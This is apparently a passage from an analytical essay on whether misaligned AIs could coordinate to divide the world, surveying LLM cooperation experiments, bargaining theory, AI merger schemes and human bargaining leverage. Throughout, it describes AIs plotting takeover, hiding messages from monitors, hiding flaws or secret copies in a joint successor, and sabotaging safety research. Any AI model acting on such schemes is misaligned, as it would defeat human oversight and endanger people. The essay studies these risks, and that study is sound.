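Language models can already read and write programs well enough to play these games. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner first tested whether models could predict what a program would do. They asked whether each of 239 strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma would cooperate for ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the researchers hid the strategies' names, and 84% of the time when they replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string. Newer models are probably better, but misjudging about one program in six would be alarming if the world were at stake. The people who wrote these strategies also weren't trying to fool a reader.

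Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had copies of Kimi-K2, an open model, write programs to play against each other. A program could read its opponent's code while playing, and after each match each copy could study the other's program and rewrite its own. The researchers told some copies to score as many points as possible, others to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and a third group to deceive their opponents wherever that would help. Each pairing played ten matches, and the researchers repeated the series ten times.

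The deceptive models tried to exploit their opponents most often and sometimes wrote code designed to mislead, but they did not do much better than their opponents. The programs inspected their opponents' code most in the first match and much less after that, as the models learned to respond to how the opponent had played. In the prisoner's dilemma, they settled on simple strategies of answering cooperation with cooperation and defection with defection. The models therefore cooperated partly because they played each other repeatedly, and the experiment provides little evidence about a single deal that depends on reading code.

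Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner simulated a population in which successful types of model became more common, and the results depended on the game. In the prisoner's dilemma, both the cooperative and the deceptive models could form stable populations. In a second game, in which players collected coins on a grid, the models that simply maximized points took over.

Glass tried replacing code with plain English. Each player's strategy is a document describing how it would divide 60 units, either sharing them equally or taking them all, after reading the other player's document. A language model reads both documents and carries out the strategy of the player dividing the units. In a tournament among nine documents, the winning document described a player that shares only with those that would share with it. It scored 59.1, compared with 48.1 for always sharing and 40.4 for always taking. Three language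 models mostly agreed about what the documents implied, with two of them matching the first in 79 and 78 of the 81 pairings.

When two copies of the winning document meet, the same circular problem arises as with the proof-seeking programs, because sharing and taking are both consistent with "share if the other would share with me". The proof-seeking programs need Löb's theorem to resolve it, while the language model reading the documents simply chose to share. Glass describes this as a feature of that model, so AIs could not count on every model to make the same choice.

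The game also made cooperation easier in two ways. First, Glass assumed diminishing returns, so a share was worth about five times as much to the recipient as to the giver. Second, the language model always did what the document said, so nobody could describe one strategy and follow another. That kind of deception is the main thing an AI would need to worry about in a real partner.

### Reasoning alike

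Two AIs that can't inspect each other might still cooperate because they make decisions in the same way. Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* describes a version of a thought experiment by the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. Twenty people receive a letter asking them to reply with C or D, without contacting one another. Replying C gives each of the other 19 people $2, and replying D gives the sender $5. Whatever the others do, each person is $5 better off replying D. But each person gets $38 if everyone replies C and only $5 if everyone replies D.

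Now suppose the 20 people are exact copies of one another in identical circumstances. They will all send the same reply, so each will get $38 if they reply C and $5 if they don't. Replying C therefore seems better, even though one copy's letter has no effect on what the others write. Hofstadter called this kind of cooperation superrationality.

Philosophers disagree about whether the argument works. According to causal decision theory, you should consider only what your choice will cause. Your letter doesn't change anyone else's, so you should reply D. According to evidential decision theory, you should also consider what your choice indicates about the choices of others, so you should reply C. Yudkowsky and Soares have proposed a third approach, functional decision theory. Under this theory, you should choose as if you were setting the result of your decision procedure everywhere that procedure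 runs, so copies should cooperate. People often call theories of this sort logical decision theories.

The argument may sound less fanciful for AIs than for people, because AI companies run many copies of the same model. If it works, cooperation based on it would also be very hard to block, because the AIs wouldn't need to exchange any messages.

The argument favors waiting only if the AIs are similar enough to be likely to make the same choice. In the earlier example of two AIs that could each strike first, each got 45 if both waited and 20 if both struck, while an AI that struck alone got 55 and left the other with 10. Let p be the chance that the other AI makes the same choice, whichever choice that is. Waiting is worth 45p + 10(1 − p), and striking is worth 20p + 55(1 − p). An AI that accepts the argument should wait if p is above about 0.64. An AI that follows causal decision theory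 should strike however high p is.

The similarity also has to apply to this particular decision. Two AIs might agree about almost everything in ordinary work and still differ over whether to betray an ally, especially if one is stronger or has different goals. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022), by Oesterheld and several colleagues, conjectures that AIs could cooperate if they knew their training was similar. That would favor deals between AIs from the same developer over deals between AIs from rival developers.

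Agreeing on how to make decisions leads AI systems to cooperate only if the method they agree on favors cooperation. Some writers expect superintelligences to become alike wherever they come from, because some ways of reasoning are better than others and every superintelligence would find the better ones. Even if that's right, the reasoning they converge on could lead them both to attack.

Knowing more about a partner can also weaken the link. If one AI sees the other preparing an attack, its own decision to wait is no longer a good reason to expect the other to wait. Oesterheld, who defends superrationality, thinks our own choices usually add little to the other evidence we have about people. He therefore expects the idea to matter little for dealings on Earth and is more interested in applying it to distant civilizations that can't observe each other. Rival AIs on the same planet could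 learn a lot about each other, so they might have less use for it.

Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, tested whether language models respond to this kind of reasoning. They had nine models play a single prisoner's dilemma and told each one how similar it was to its opponent, on a scale from 0% to 100%. Six of the models always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, switching to full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%. Of the other three, GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80% similarity, 70% of the time, and never at 100%. The older GPT-4o chose more or less at random.

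The models' written reasoning suggests that many of them were following Hofstadter's argument. They rarely mentioned the common good, and most wrote that they were trying to maximize their own score. As the similarity score rose, they reasoned more often that the other player would do as they did. GPT-5.4 mini, however, tended to reason that it couldn't affect its opponent's choice, in line with causal decision theory. Kundu and colleagues also cite an evaluation by Anthropic in which more capable models leaned more toward evidential decision theory. If that trend continues, this route to cooperation could become more important.

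However, the models were bad at judging whether the scores meant anything. When Kundu and colleagues told them that the score came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 still treated it as a reason to cooperate. Only two of the five models in this test recognized that such scores were meaningless, and even when they were given a score of 100%, one cooperated about 25% of the time and the other about 67%.

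The models also overestimated how similar they were. On a set of very difficult exam questions, their answers differed so much that scores based on agreement led to almost no cooperation, and the pairs achieved only 2% of what they could have gained by always cooperating instead of always defecting. When the models instead judged their similarity by reading each other's answers and reasoning, they achieved 62%. The misplaced trust helped here because both models shared it, but an opponent that knew about the weakness could easily exploit it.

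### Repeated dealings and reputation

People often cooperate without knowing how the other person thinks, because they expect to meet again. Suppose two players get 2 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a player who defects alone gets 3 and leaves the other with 0. Suppose also that each cooperates until the other defects, and then defects forever. Defecting first gains a player one point now but loses it one point in every later round. If there is always an 80% chance of another round, the player can expect four later rounds, so it loses four points on average to gain one. If the chance is below 50%, the player gains more than it loses by defecting first.

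Cooperation in a repeated game depends on neither player knowing which round will be the last. If they knew, both would defect in that round. They would then have nothing to lose by defecting in the round before it, and so on back to the beginning. AIs planning to divide the world face a version of this problem, because they can foresee a moment when people are beaten and one AI could take everything. An AI that succeeded would face no later rounds in which it could be punished. Repeated dealings can therefore support a division only if each AI would remain strong enough after a betrayal to punish the other.

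Reputation can work even between partners who have never met, as long as each can find out how the other behaved in the past. AIs might have an advantage over people here, because an AI could look at how thousands of copies of a potential partner had treated others. But those records would mostly come from small deals, in which there is little to gain by cheating, and a secret plot against people would leave no public record.

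In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of encouraging cooperation among six language models playing four games with the same basic conflict as the prisoner's dilemma. They told each model to maximize its own points. In the table, 0% is what the models would get if they all defected, and 100% if they all cooperated.

| Arrangement | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|
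| One game with nothing added | 7% |
| Repeated games with the same partners | 59% |
| Changing partners, with a record of their recent games | 32% |
| Changing partners, with a record that also covers those partners' own partners | 23% |
| A mediator that can play on the models' behalf | 70% |
| Contracts that attach payments to choices | 80% |

The newer models almost always defected when they played only once. Repetition helped a lot, and the share rose to 99% when Tewolde and colleagues simulated a population in which the more successful models spread. Reputation was much less effective. Strangely, the models cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record. They also cooperated more when future games were less likely, although in theory they should have cooperated less.

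In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), language models played 100 rounds and generally cooperated more than people had in an earlier study. The difference was largest when opponents kept changing, although Tewolde and colleagues found little cooperation in that condition.

Instructions can make a large difference to results like these. In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026), four recent models produced aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The cooperative strategies cooperated with one another at least 99% of the time. The aggressive strategies cooperated with one another at most about 8% of the time for three of the models, and 41% of the time for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A model's record under one set of instructions may therefore be a poor guide to how it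 will treat a partner under another.

Mediators and contracts worked best in *CoopEval*, where the software running the game carried out the mediator's plan and made every payment a contract required, so no model had to trust another to do it. AIs dividing the world would have to find or build something else to enforce their agreements.

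## How could a division be fixed in place and enforced?

An AI that reads its partner's code or checks the partner's track record learns how the partner is likely to behave now. But a division of the world would have to last much longer, and the strongest reason to break it might appear only after both sides had done what they agreed to do.

The discussion of Dai's 2019 post on coordination contains an example with two countries, A and B. Both know that A would win with probability 0.9 in a war that would cost each of them $1 trillion. If the winner gets a prize worth $10 trillion, war is worth an average of 0.9 × 10 − 1 = $8 trillion to A and 0.1 × 10 − 1 = $0 to B. Any settlement that gives A between $8 trillion and $10 trillion, and B the rest, is therefore better for both than war.

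Suppose A and B agree that A gets $9 trillion and B gets $1 trillion. If the odds and costs of war stay the same, A will keep the deal without being forced to, because war is still worth only $8 trillion to it. But if the deal requires B to let A's army in, A could then seize the rest with 99% certainty at a cost of $0.1 trillion, so breaking the deal would be worth $9.8 trillion. B would foresee this and expect to end up with nothing. If war would cost B less than $1 trillion, B would do better to fight now, while it still has a one-in-ten chance of winning. This is true even if A promises sincerely, because its incentives will change once its army is inside.

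### Why good bargains fail

*Rationalist explanations for war* (Fearon, 1995) gives a general version of this calculation. Let p be A's chance of winning, and let a and b be the losses A and B would suffer from fighting, whoever wins, as fractions of the prize's value. War is worth p − a to A and 1 − p − b to B, so both would rather settle than fight if A's share is between p − a and p + b. In the example, that range is 0.8 to 1. Such a range always exists if fighting causes some loss, the prize is divisible and neither side likes gambling for its own sake.

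When two sides fight anyway, Fearon mainly blames either a secret that one of them has a strong reason to keep or a commitment problem. Commitment problems arise even between parties with no secrets, so AIs would not escape them just by being good at finding out the facts.

A division can be harder to maintain when striking first gives an advantage. Suppose two equally strong AIs are dividing 100 units, and each would lose 10 units by fighting a war for all of them. If it makes no difference who attacks first, neither gains by attacking under any split between 40–60 and 60–40. If the attacker wins 55% of the time, each AI needs at least 45 units to have no reason to attack, so fewer splits will hold. If the attacker wins 65% of the time, each needs at least 55 of the 100 units, so no split will hold.

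Another difficulty is that some of the things AIs might divide are also sources of power. In 1939, Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some tiny islands that Stalin seems to have thought necessary for the defense of Leningrad, and the two countries went to war. One of the Finns' main reasons for refusing was that they expected Stalin to use the islands to press for more. Data centers and chip factories could cause the same problem between AIs, since an AI that gives them up becomes easier to attack. Fearon adds that this causes war only if even the smallest possible transfer greatly changes the odds of winning one. Two AIs that could trade computing power one machine at a time might avoid the problem.

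The balance of power can also shift by itself, as in the earlier example of an AI that will be much stronger next year. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, calculates how large a shift has to be to cause a war. Suppose war destroys 20% of the prize, and the declining side cares about the future almost as much as the present. It will attack if its rival's chance of winning is about to rise by more than 25 percentage points, because losing a 25% chance of winning the remaining 80% is as bad as losing the 20% that war destroys. A rise of five points a year need not cause a war, even if it continues for a decade, because the rising side can offer compensation at each small step. A division between AIs would therefore be harder to maintain if a single new model could suddenly change the odds.

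The rising side could prevent the war by giving away some of its new strength. Fearon notes that European powers that gained territory sometimes did this by letting their rivals gain some too. An AI that found a much better training method might likewise share it with its partner, if the partner could find out about the discovery.

### Separate territories

The simplest division gives each AI control of its own region or its own kind of resource. Each AI stays strong enough to punish a betrayal, so the deal can hold as long as the shares roughly match what each could win by fighting.

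Circumstances may help enforce a division. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* gives the example of lending an expensive camera, which seems less risky with a sibling than with a stranger because siblings will keep meeting. Geography can make a military threat more or less believable. Two AIs in separate star systems might have little hope of a successful surprise attack, but AIs on separate continents would have less protection, since a cyberattack can cross an ocean in a fraction of a second.

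Guarding a border forever also takes resources. Powell points out that two sides may fight if permanent defense would take more resources than trying to remove the threat for good. In the earlier example of two evenly matched AIs with 100 units between them, fighting was worth 40 units to each, and the winner would no longer need any defense. If each AI holds 50 units and must use more than 10 of them for defense, both do better to fight. Disarming together would be better still, but each would have to trust the other not to rearm.

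### A lottery for everything

Some goals can't be even partly met with half the world. In *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers*, Dai (2008) imagined a paperclip AI and a staple AI that each get one unit of utility if at least 60% of the accessible universe is turned into their product, and nothing otherwise. An even split would give both AIs nothing, while flipping a coin for the whole universe would give each a 50% chance of getting its one unit.

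People occasionally settle disputes by lottery. Fearon mentions that Mafia bosses have apparently used lotteries to share out construction contracts without fighting. Powell argues that war is a lottery that destroys part of the prize. Both sides would therefore gain by drawing lots with the same odds as war, as in Gatlen's lottery between an American and a Chinese AI, even if they can't divide the prize.

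The loser of a draw may have reason to attack anyway. In the two-country example, A and B could roll a ten-sided die that gives A everything on nine of the ten numbers. If A loses the roll, it gets nothing by keeping its word, while war is still worth $8 trillion to it, so it attacks. A's total chance of taking everything is then 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.99, so agreeing to roll cuts B's chance of surviving from 0.1 to 0.01. Powell compares this to arbitration, which saves two companies the cost of a trial only if the loser can't go to court afterward.

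A lottery needs stronger enforcement than a division of territory, because the loser has nothing left to protect by keeping the peace. The AIs could solve this by handing over their resources before the draw, but they would need something to hold those resources for the winner.

### Merging into one successor

A merger provides a jointly built successor to receive everything the AIs own. If their utility functions are U1 and U2, the simplest successor maximizes

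w × U1 + (1 − w) × U2,

where w is a number between 0 and 1 that they agree on beforehand. The fictional treaty in *AI 2027* also relies on an AI that both sides design together.

Dai thought a merger would be easier to enforce than a continuing trade. The two AIs need to check the successor only once, while building it, and Dai expected this to be much easier than proving what program an existing AI is running. After the handover, neither AI has any resources left to cheat with. AIs could also rewrite themselves to share one utility function, but they would need a trusted third party to check that everyone had done so. Dai noted that this process might stop when only two groups were left, because nobody would remain to act as the third party.

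Before they can choose w, the AIs have to agree on a common scale for their utilities. Multiplying U1 by 1,000 would change nothing about how the first AI behaves by itself, but it would make the successor care about almost nothing except U1. They could fix the scale by giving each AI a utility of 0 if it gets nothing and 1 if it gets everything.

Even then, the weight given to the first AI's goal is not the same as the share of the world that the successor would devote to it. The table shows that share.

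| w | Value proportional to resources | Value grows with square root |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Any split is equally good | 50% |
| 0.6 | 100% | 69% |
| 0.75 | 100% | 90% |

Two AIs could enforce a division by building a successor that pursues a weighted sum of their goals. If both AIs value resources in proportion to their amount, the successor gives everything to the goal with the larger weight, even if the difference is small, because each ton of steel adds slightly more to the sum when used for that goal. If extra resources matter less to each AI the more it has, the successor gives both goals something. The AIs would therefore have to bargain over the outcome first and then look for a weight that produces it.

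In 1950, the mathematician John Nash proposed a standard solution to such bargaining problems. It calculates how much each side gains compared with having no deal, multiplies the two gains, and selects the outcome with the largest product. In the war example, A would get $8 trillion without a deal and B would get nothing. The product is largest when A gets $9 trillion and B gets $1 trillion, because each then gains $1 trillion, for a product of 1. If A got $9.5 trillion instead, the gains would be $1.5 trillion and $0.5 trillion, for a product of 0.75. The Nash solution therefore splits the savings from avoiding war equally, but A gets nine times as much overall because it could expect so much from fighting.

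Dai's 60% example shows that there may be no weight that produces a fair bargain. Suppose w is 0.5, and the successor would have a 92% chance of success if it made paperclips and a 90% chance if it made staples. Making paperclips is then worth 0.5 × 0.92 = 0.46 to the successor, making staples is worth 0.45, and flipping a coin between them is worth 0.455. The successor therefore always makes paperclips, and the staple AI, which can work this out beforehand, refuses to merge.

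Lowering w slightly would make the successor choose staples every time, so the paperclip AI would refuse to merge. Both AIs would accept a successor that flipped a coin, since each would have a roughly 45% chance of getting its preferred outcome. But an agent that maximizes expected utility never does better by flipping a coin than by taking its best option. Dai concluded that two rational AIs might refuse to merge into a rational one and yet agree to merge into an "irrational" one, so we shouldn't expect AIs to obey standard decision theory.

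This is less of a barrier than it sounds. The AIs could hold a lottery by giving their resources to a machine that flips a coin, sets w to 1 or 0 depending on the result, and from then on behaves like any other maximizer. The loser would have no resources left to fight the outcome.

### When the parties disagree about the facts

In Dai's second example, two AIs find a locked safe. Each attempt to open it costs $1, which either AI could otherwise use to gain 2 units of utility, and the contents are worth 3 units to each. Each AI is 90% sure that it knows the combination, but their combinations differ. Acting alone, each would pay to try its guess, because the expected gain of 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 units is more than 2. A successor that averaged their beliefs would leave the safe alone, because it would give each guess a 45% chance, making an attempt worth only 1.35 units. The two AIs would foresee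 this and again refuse to merge.

Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, worked out how a jointly owned machine must act when its owners hold different beliefs. He required that no other way of running the machine would be better for one owner without being worse for the other, as judged by each owner's own beliefs. To meet this requirement, the machine must use each owner's beliefs to judge what serves that owner's goals. It must also give more weight over time to the goals of whichever owner better predicts what the machine observes.

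In Critch's example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each values a whole cake at 30 and half a cake at 20. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot's sensors, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. If the robot always splits the cake, each gets 20. If it instead gives the whole cake to Alice when it sees red and to Bob when it sees green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both are happy to make this bet because each trusts their own prediction, even though the amount of cake stays the same.

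No fixed weight can make the robot do this. If Alice's weight is between one-third and two-thirds, the robot splits the cake whatever it sees. Outside that range, it favors the same person every time. At exactly one-third or two-thirds, there is one person who never gets the whole cake. The weights therefore have to change with the evidence. The robot multiplies each owner's weight by the probability that the owner gave to what the robot saw. If the weights start out equal and the cake looks red, Alice's becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Bob's becomes 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. The robot then gives Alice's goals nine times as much weight as Bob's.

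Small differences would compound quickly. Suppose one AI keeps assigning 60% probability to what the successor then observes, and the other keeps assigning 50%. If they began with equal weights, the better predictor would have about six times the other's weight after ten observations, and more than 9,000 times after fifty. The other AI would have lost nearly all its influence without anyone breaking the agreement.

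This matters only if the AIs still disagree after telling each other what they know. Critch assumes that they do, and notes that the weights never change if the parties begin with the same beliefs. Two AIs that pooled their data before merging might have little left to disagree about. When the result came up in the 2019 discussion, Dai replied that AIs able to merge would adopt ways of making decisions that still worked after a merger. Dai suspected that one existing theory might already do this, but had not thought it through.

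### Could AIs make it work?

One objection in that discussion was that bargaining over shares is a big obstacle to cooperation, and that nobody had explained why AIs would find it easier than people do. Dai replied that enforcement is usually the larger problem. For example, big companies lose a lot to shirking and office politics because they have no way to enforce an agreement to stop. Dai also suggested that AIs able to inspect their own utility functions could put those functions into a formula like Nash's to settle their shares.

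The formula's result would be only as reliable as its inputs, though. Critch warns that each party has a reason to exaggerate what it would get without a deal. Each also has a reason to make threats. If B in the war example built a weapon that raised the cost of war to A from $1 trillion to $3 trillion, the Nash solution would give B $2 trillion instead of $1 trillion. If the weapon cost less than $1 trillion, B would gain from building it even without using it. Two AIs preparing to negotiate might therefore start an arms race.

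Secrets make it harder for rivals to agree on a division. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at 50% if it attacked at once. Fearon explains that Japan couldn't correct the Russians' mistake, because they would have had no reason to believe a boast, and a detailed explanation would have revealed the plan of attack. An AI that had found a secret way into its rival's computers would face the same problem, because the rival would close the hole as soon as it heard about it. The rival could promise a larger share in return for proof of such a secret, but it would need a way to bind itself to that promise before it saw the proof.

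Another objection is that the merger formula assumes each AI has a utility function to contribute. In a neural network, whatever plays that role might be spread through billions of weights and mixed up with everything else the network does. Dai answered that the AIs could isolate the parts of each network that evaluate outcomes and train the successor on a weighted average of their outputs, without writing their goals down as equations. Dai expected AIs that could separate their goals in this way to outcompete those that couldn't, because they would be able to merge. That may be right in the long run, but the first powerful AIs would come from whatever training methods their developers happened to use, and they might not be able to separate their goals.

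The AIs would also have to build the successor without either sabotaging it. One proposal is to build it in a place that both can watch, transfer resources to it gradually, and shut down the originals at the end. Either AI might still hold something back at the last moment. Dai suggested removing the reward for doing so. If B failed to hand over its resources, the successor would act as A would have acted alone, and if A failed to, the successor would act as B would have. Each AI could then hand over its resources first without ending up worse off than if it had kept them.

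This deals with an AI that openly backs out, but not with one that only appears to cooperate. An AI might hide a flaw in the successor's design so that the AI could take control later, or secretly keep a copy of itself and computers to run it on. The AIs might find such tricks hard to detect even in a system they had built together, because the successor would have to be at least as capable as they were to protect what they gave it.

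The possibility of secret copies led to a more general objection. People can't easily run from the law because they have bodies, but a program that breaks an agreement can copy itself to another country and carry on under another name. AIs might also differ from one another much more than people do, which would make it harder for them to predict each other. Dai replied that developers, or competition among AIs, will eventually produce a far wider range of minds than biological evolution did. Some of those minds should be much better than people at coordinating, which would give them an advantage over the rest. Dai conceded that they might still lose, because an AI might have to give up something else of value to be good at coordinating.

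The other AIs might not need to catch an AI that cheated and escaped in order to punish it. If it wanted to make paperclips, for example, they could take its steel, wherever its copies were hiding. They could also require each AI to put down a deposit in advance, which it would lose if it cheated. In *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices*, Sun, Crapis and colleagues describe cryptographic systems that people already use to hold software agents to their commitments when real money is at stake. They doubt that current methods for getting AIs to cooperate would withstand real-world incentives and attacks. A deposit also deters an AI only if it is worth more than the AI could gain by cheating, so no deposit would be large enough if the AI could gain the whole world. And an AI that had taken over the computers running the system could take the deposit back.

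## Why might people be left out of the bargain?

Two AIs that build a joint successor could give people's goals some weight in it, and two AIs that divide up territory could leave people the Earth. If the AIs were dividing a galaxy, they would give up almost nothing by doing this. So anyone who predicts that they would exclude people has to explain why. Several of the usual reasons given for excluding people also apply to AIs.

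### People can't check what an AI means

Ruthenis argues that a superintelligence would eventually work out how to state its own goals precisely, even if they began as patterns in a neural network. It could then write those goals into a joint successor and check that the successor had them. People can't do this with their own goals. If they could, they would know how to build an aligned AI and would have no need to play misaligned ones off against each other. An AI could offer to teach people the method, but they couldn't tell a real method from a fake one.

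Promises not to attack raise the same difficulty. Suppose an AI invents a weapon that could destroy both people and rival AIs, but has bound itself never to use it on anyone who can inspect its code and has verifiably made the same commitment. Other AIs might meet both conditions, but people would not, because they can't read the AI's code and have no code of their own to show it.

People who hope AIs will inform on one another would also have to judge the accusations. If one AI reports that another tried to copy itself out of the company's computers, people can check the records. But if it reports a subtle flaw in a chip design that no person understands, and the accused AI offers an equally impressive defense, people may have no way to tell which AI is right. AIs worried about informers would therefore prefer such obscure plots, though this would rule out many simpler plots.

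This reason for excluding people assumes that AIs can understand one another by interpreting their neural networks. *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well*, a question posted on the forum LessWrong, compares the idea to people coordinating by looking at each other's MRI scans. If AIs are no better than people at interpreting neural networks, they have no advantage over people in understanding one another. The argument may therefore hold for superintelligences but not for the systems that come before them.

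People can also check some of what an AI offers more easily than the rest. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* describes evidence of misalignment as the easiest to check. If an AI points out where its copies secretly sabotaged safety research, people can inspect that work. A promise not to take over is much harder to check, because people can usually confirm it only in hindsight.

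### An AI can't be sure that people will keep their promises

*Being honest with AIs*, an essay from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, points out that people have a lot of control over what an AI sees and remembers. A company could show an AI a forged contract and forged emails from its executives. If the AI revealed what it would accept, the company could erase the AI's memory of the conversation and start again with that knowledge. The taxonomy adds that developers can already make a model believe plausible falsehoods by training it on tens of thousands of invented documents.

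Developers also have a record of deceiving AIs. According to Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?*, they often test models for misbehavior by placing them in high-stakes situations without telling them the situations are simulated. Alexa Pan of Redwood Research told the magazine that AIs will be wary of deals because developers have a special incentive to trick them into revealing misalignment.

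An AI that believed an offer was genuine would still have to judge whether the people making it could keep their word. A company can't commit resources that belong to future generations, and it may no longer exist when the time comes to hand over what it promised. A government can promise more, but later governments can break its promises. If each new government had a 90% chance of honoring its predecessors' promise, the promise would have about a 35% chance of surviving ten changes of government.

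Lukas Finnveden's *Notes on cooperating with unaligned AIs* illustrates how doubts about whether people will keep their promises can reduce the value of an offer to an AI. Suppose people sincerely offer an AI half of all future resources, but have only a 50% chance of following through. The AI might halve the offer's value again because it can't fully trust its evidence about the offer. To a risk-neutral AI, the offer is then worth 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5% of the future, enough to dissuade it from a takeover attempt with a 10% chance of success but not from one with a 20% chance. Finnveden is hesitant about giving up so much for so little protection.

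Some of these doubts may shrink as AIs become more dangerous. An AI needs mostly accurate beliefs about AI to be useful to its developer as a researcher, so it may know roughly how hard a given piece of evidence would be to fake. An AI whose developer could make it believe anything would also be less of a threat. The AI can never rule out an elaborate deception, but it may accept a good enough offer despite that risk.

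More importantly, an AI has similar reasons to distrust other AIs. Finnveden thinks people and misaligned AIs start out in a similar position, since both find it hard to make credible promises. An AI that proposes a takeover is proposing to lie and break the law, which gives other AIs reason to doubt its promises. Revolutionaries often turn on each other after they win, partly because they have destroyed the legal system that might have restrained them. Under the earlier rule, a low r, the chance that people pay, pushes an AI toward the coalition only if q, the chance that its partner keeps the deal, is not equally low.

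### People may have too little to bargain with

An AI has little reason to concede much to people who can't fight back effectively. Suppose it would beat them 99% of the time and lose only 0.5% of the prize by fighting. In Fearon's model, war is then worth 98.5% of the prize to the AI, so it would concede at most 1.5%.

That is still well over a billion stars if the whole galaxy is being divided, so weakness alone doesn't leave people with nothing. The larger problem is that people couldn't punish the AI for breaking the deal once they had given up their remaining defenses, whereas another AI that kept its own data centers and weapons could.

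Some people expect laws to solve this problem if AI develops gradually, because AIs would become powerful in an economy with courts and property rights, and would all come to rely on rules that also protected people. The usual reply is that the AIs could negotiate a new legal code that took effect once people were gone. That would be easy if they could remove people's rights without affecting their own, but harder if they held their property through human companies and courts, because each AI would then have to trust the others to recognize its claims under the new code.

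AIs would also have a reason to limit the number of parties to the bargain, since each new party could reduce the others' shares. Two AIs that share everything equally get 50% each, but only 33% each if people join as an equal third party. The loss is smaller in a larger group. With 20 AIs, an equal share for people would reduce each AI's share from 5% to about 4.8%, and people might settle for far less than an equal share.

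The same reasoning applies to the AIs. If 12 of the 20 could win without help, they would gain by dropping the other eight. A coalition has no special reason to exclude people if it needs something they have, such as control of the power supply. In a comment on Ruthenis's post, one reader predicted a different split, in which partly aligned AIs gather around humanity's goals and the misaligned ones form an opposing coalition. That would require some AIs to be partly aligned, which Ruthenis's scenario excludes.

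### The parties that talk most set the terms

Ruthenis argues that rival powers ally against weaker parties because the powers have more "bandwidth", meaning they can communicate more quickly and in more detail. Each round of negotiation gives the participants another chance to protect their interests, so the terms gradually shift against anyone who is absent. This explanation doesn't depend on reading code.

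In Ruthenis's story of the tribe, the two colonial powers meet repeatedly about other matters before the tribe's next meeting with its chosen ally. In one of those discussions, the ally hints at the tribe's hostility to gain an advantage. Its rival becomes more suspicious, which makes the tribe's plan less likely to work, so the tribe's offer loses value. Eventually the rival works out the whole scheme and makes the ally a better offer.

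AIs could greatly widen this gap. If two AIs exchanged one proposal per second and people took a day to reply, the AIs could exchange 86,400 proposals before people answered the first. In the extreme case, AIs that reasoned alike might reach an understanding without exchanging any messages. AIs might also hide messages in ordinary text or computer code. People could assign another AI to look for those messages, but Ruthenis asks what would happen if the first message it decoded was a persuasive argument for changing sides.

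The argument is most convincing when nobody can control who talks to whom, but developers have some control. Another commenter on the post, taking a software engineer's perspective, described an AI that evaluates a hospital patient's treatment plan, loses all memory of it, and is checking a building's stability milliseconds later. Such an AI wouldn't know who had sent the request or whether anyone was watching, and could hardly take part in a long negotiation. But an agent that works on one project for days has to remember what it has done, and agents that work in teams have to talk to each other. To restrict memory and communication this tightly, developers would have to give up some of the most useful ways of using AI.

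People also have the advantage of being able to negotiate openly. They can explain an offer to every AI in plain language, while AIs planning a takeover have to find each other and negotiate in secret. As long as people can read most of what AIs write, an AI may find it easier to bargain with people than with another AI.

### People's early advantage

Anyone who holds an AI's weights can run thousands of copies, reset each one to the same starting point, and change one detail to see how its behavior changes. They can also study its internal workings. An AI at a rival company can normally do none of this. Early on, then, people may understand a model better than its potential allies do.

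Methods that help AIs trust each other would often help people oversee them too. If AIs planned a takeover by email, an overseer could open an account, pose as an AI and ask about the plan. If AIs had a reliable way to read each other's intentions, their developers would want to use it first. It would therefore be odd, though not impossible, for AIs to trust each other easily while people still had no hope of overseeing them.

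Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* argues that people have a "massive asymmetric advantage" over later AIs in bargaining with an early misaligned AI. An early AI that is too weak to take over can expect a more capable model to replace it, possibly one with different goals. It could help its successor seize power in the hope of a reward, but the two can't agree on terms in advance because the successor doesn't exist yet. People can already discuss terms with the early AI openly.

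People's control over AI systems gives them a real advantage in bargaining, but one that is easy to overstate. Transformer reports that current ways of controlling AI, such as monitoring a model's behavior and written reasoning, often fall short. Control also makes people's promises to a model harder to trust, because a developer that can restart a conversation a thousand times to test an AI's honesty can use the same method to cheat it.

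Redwood Research expects the balance to shift sharply once AIs can do all the work of AI research. Such AIs would probably be better at planning a takeover, and they would gain power over their developer's work while people lost track of what they were doing. In the essay's fictional example, the last AI worth making a deal with is in use in March 2028, and its dangerous successor arrives that December. According to the taxonomy, the gap could be much shorter. If a model improved very suddenly, people might go straight from not needing its cooperation to being unable to offer enough to get it.

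Others argue that people could keep this advantage by using AI to develop better tools for understanding AI, so their ability to check a model might keep up with the model's ability to deceive them. Skeptics answer that a tool would have to be about as smart as the model it inspects, and people would then have to trust the tool. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky allows that people could solve alignment with a hundred years and unlimited retries, but he argues that they won't get the retries. Experiments on copies of a weak model are useful only if they show how a model will behave once it is strong enough to win.

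### The colonial analogy

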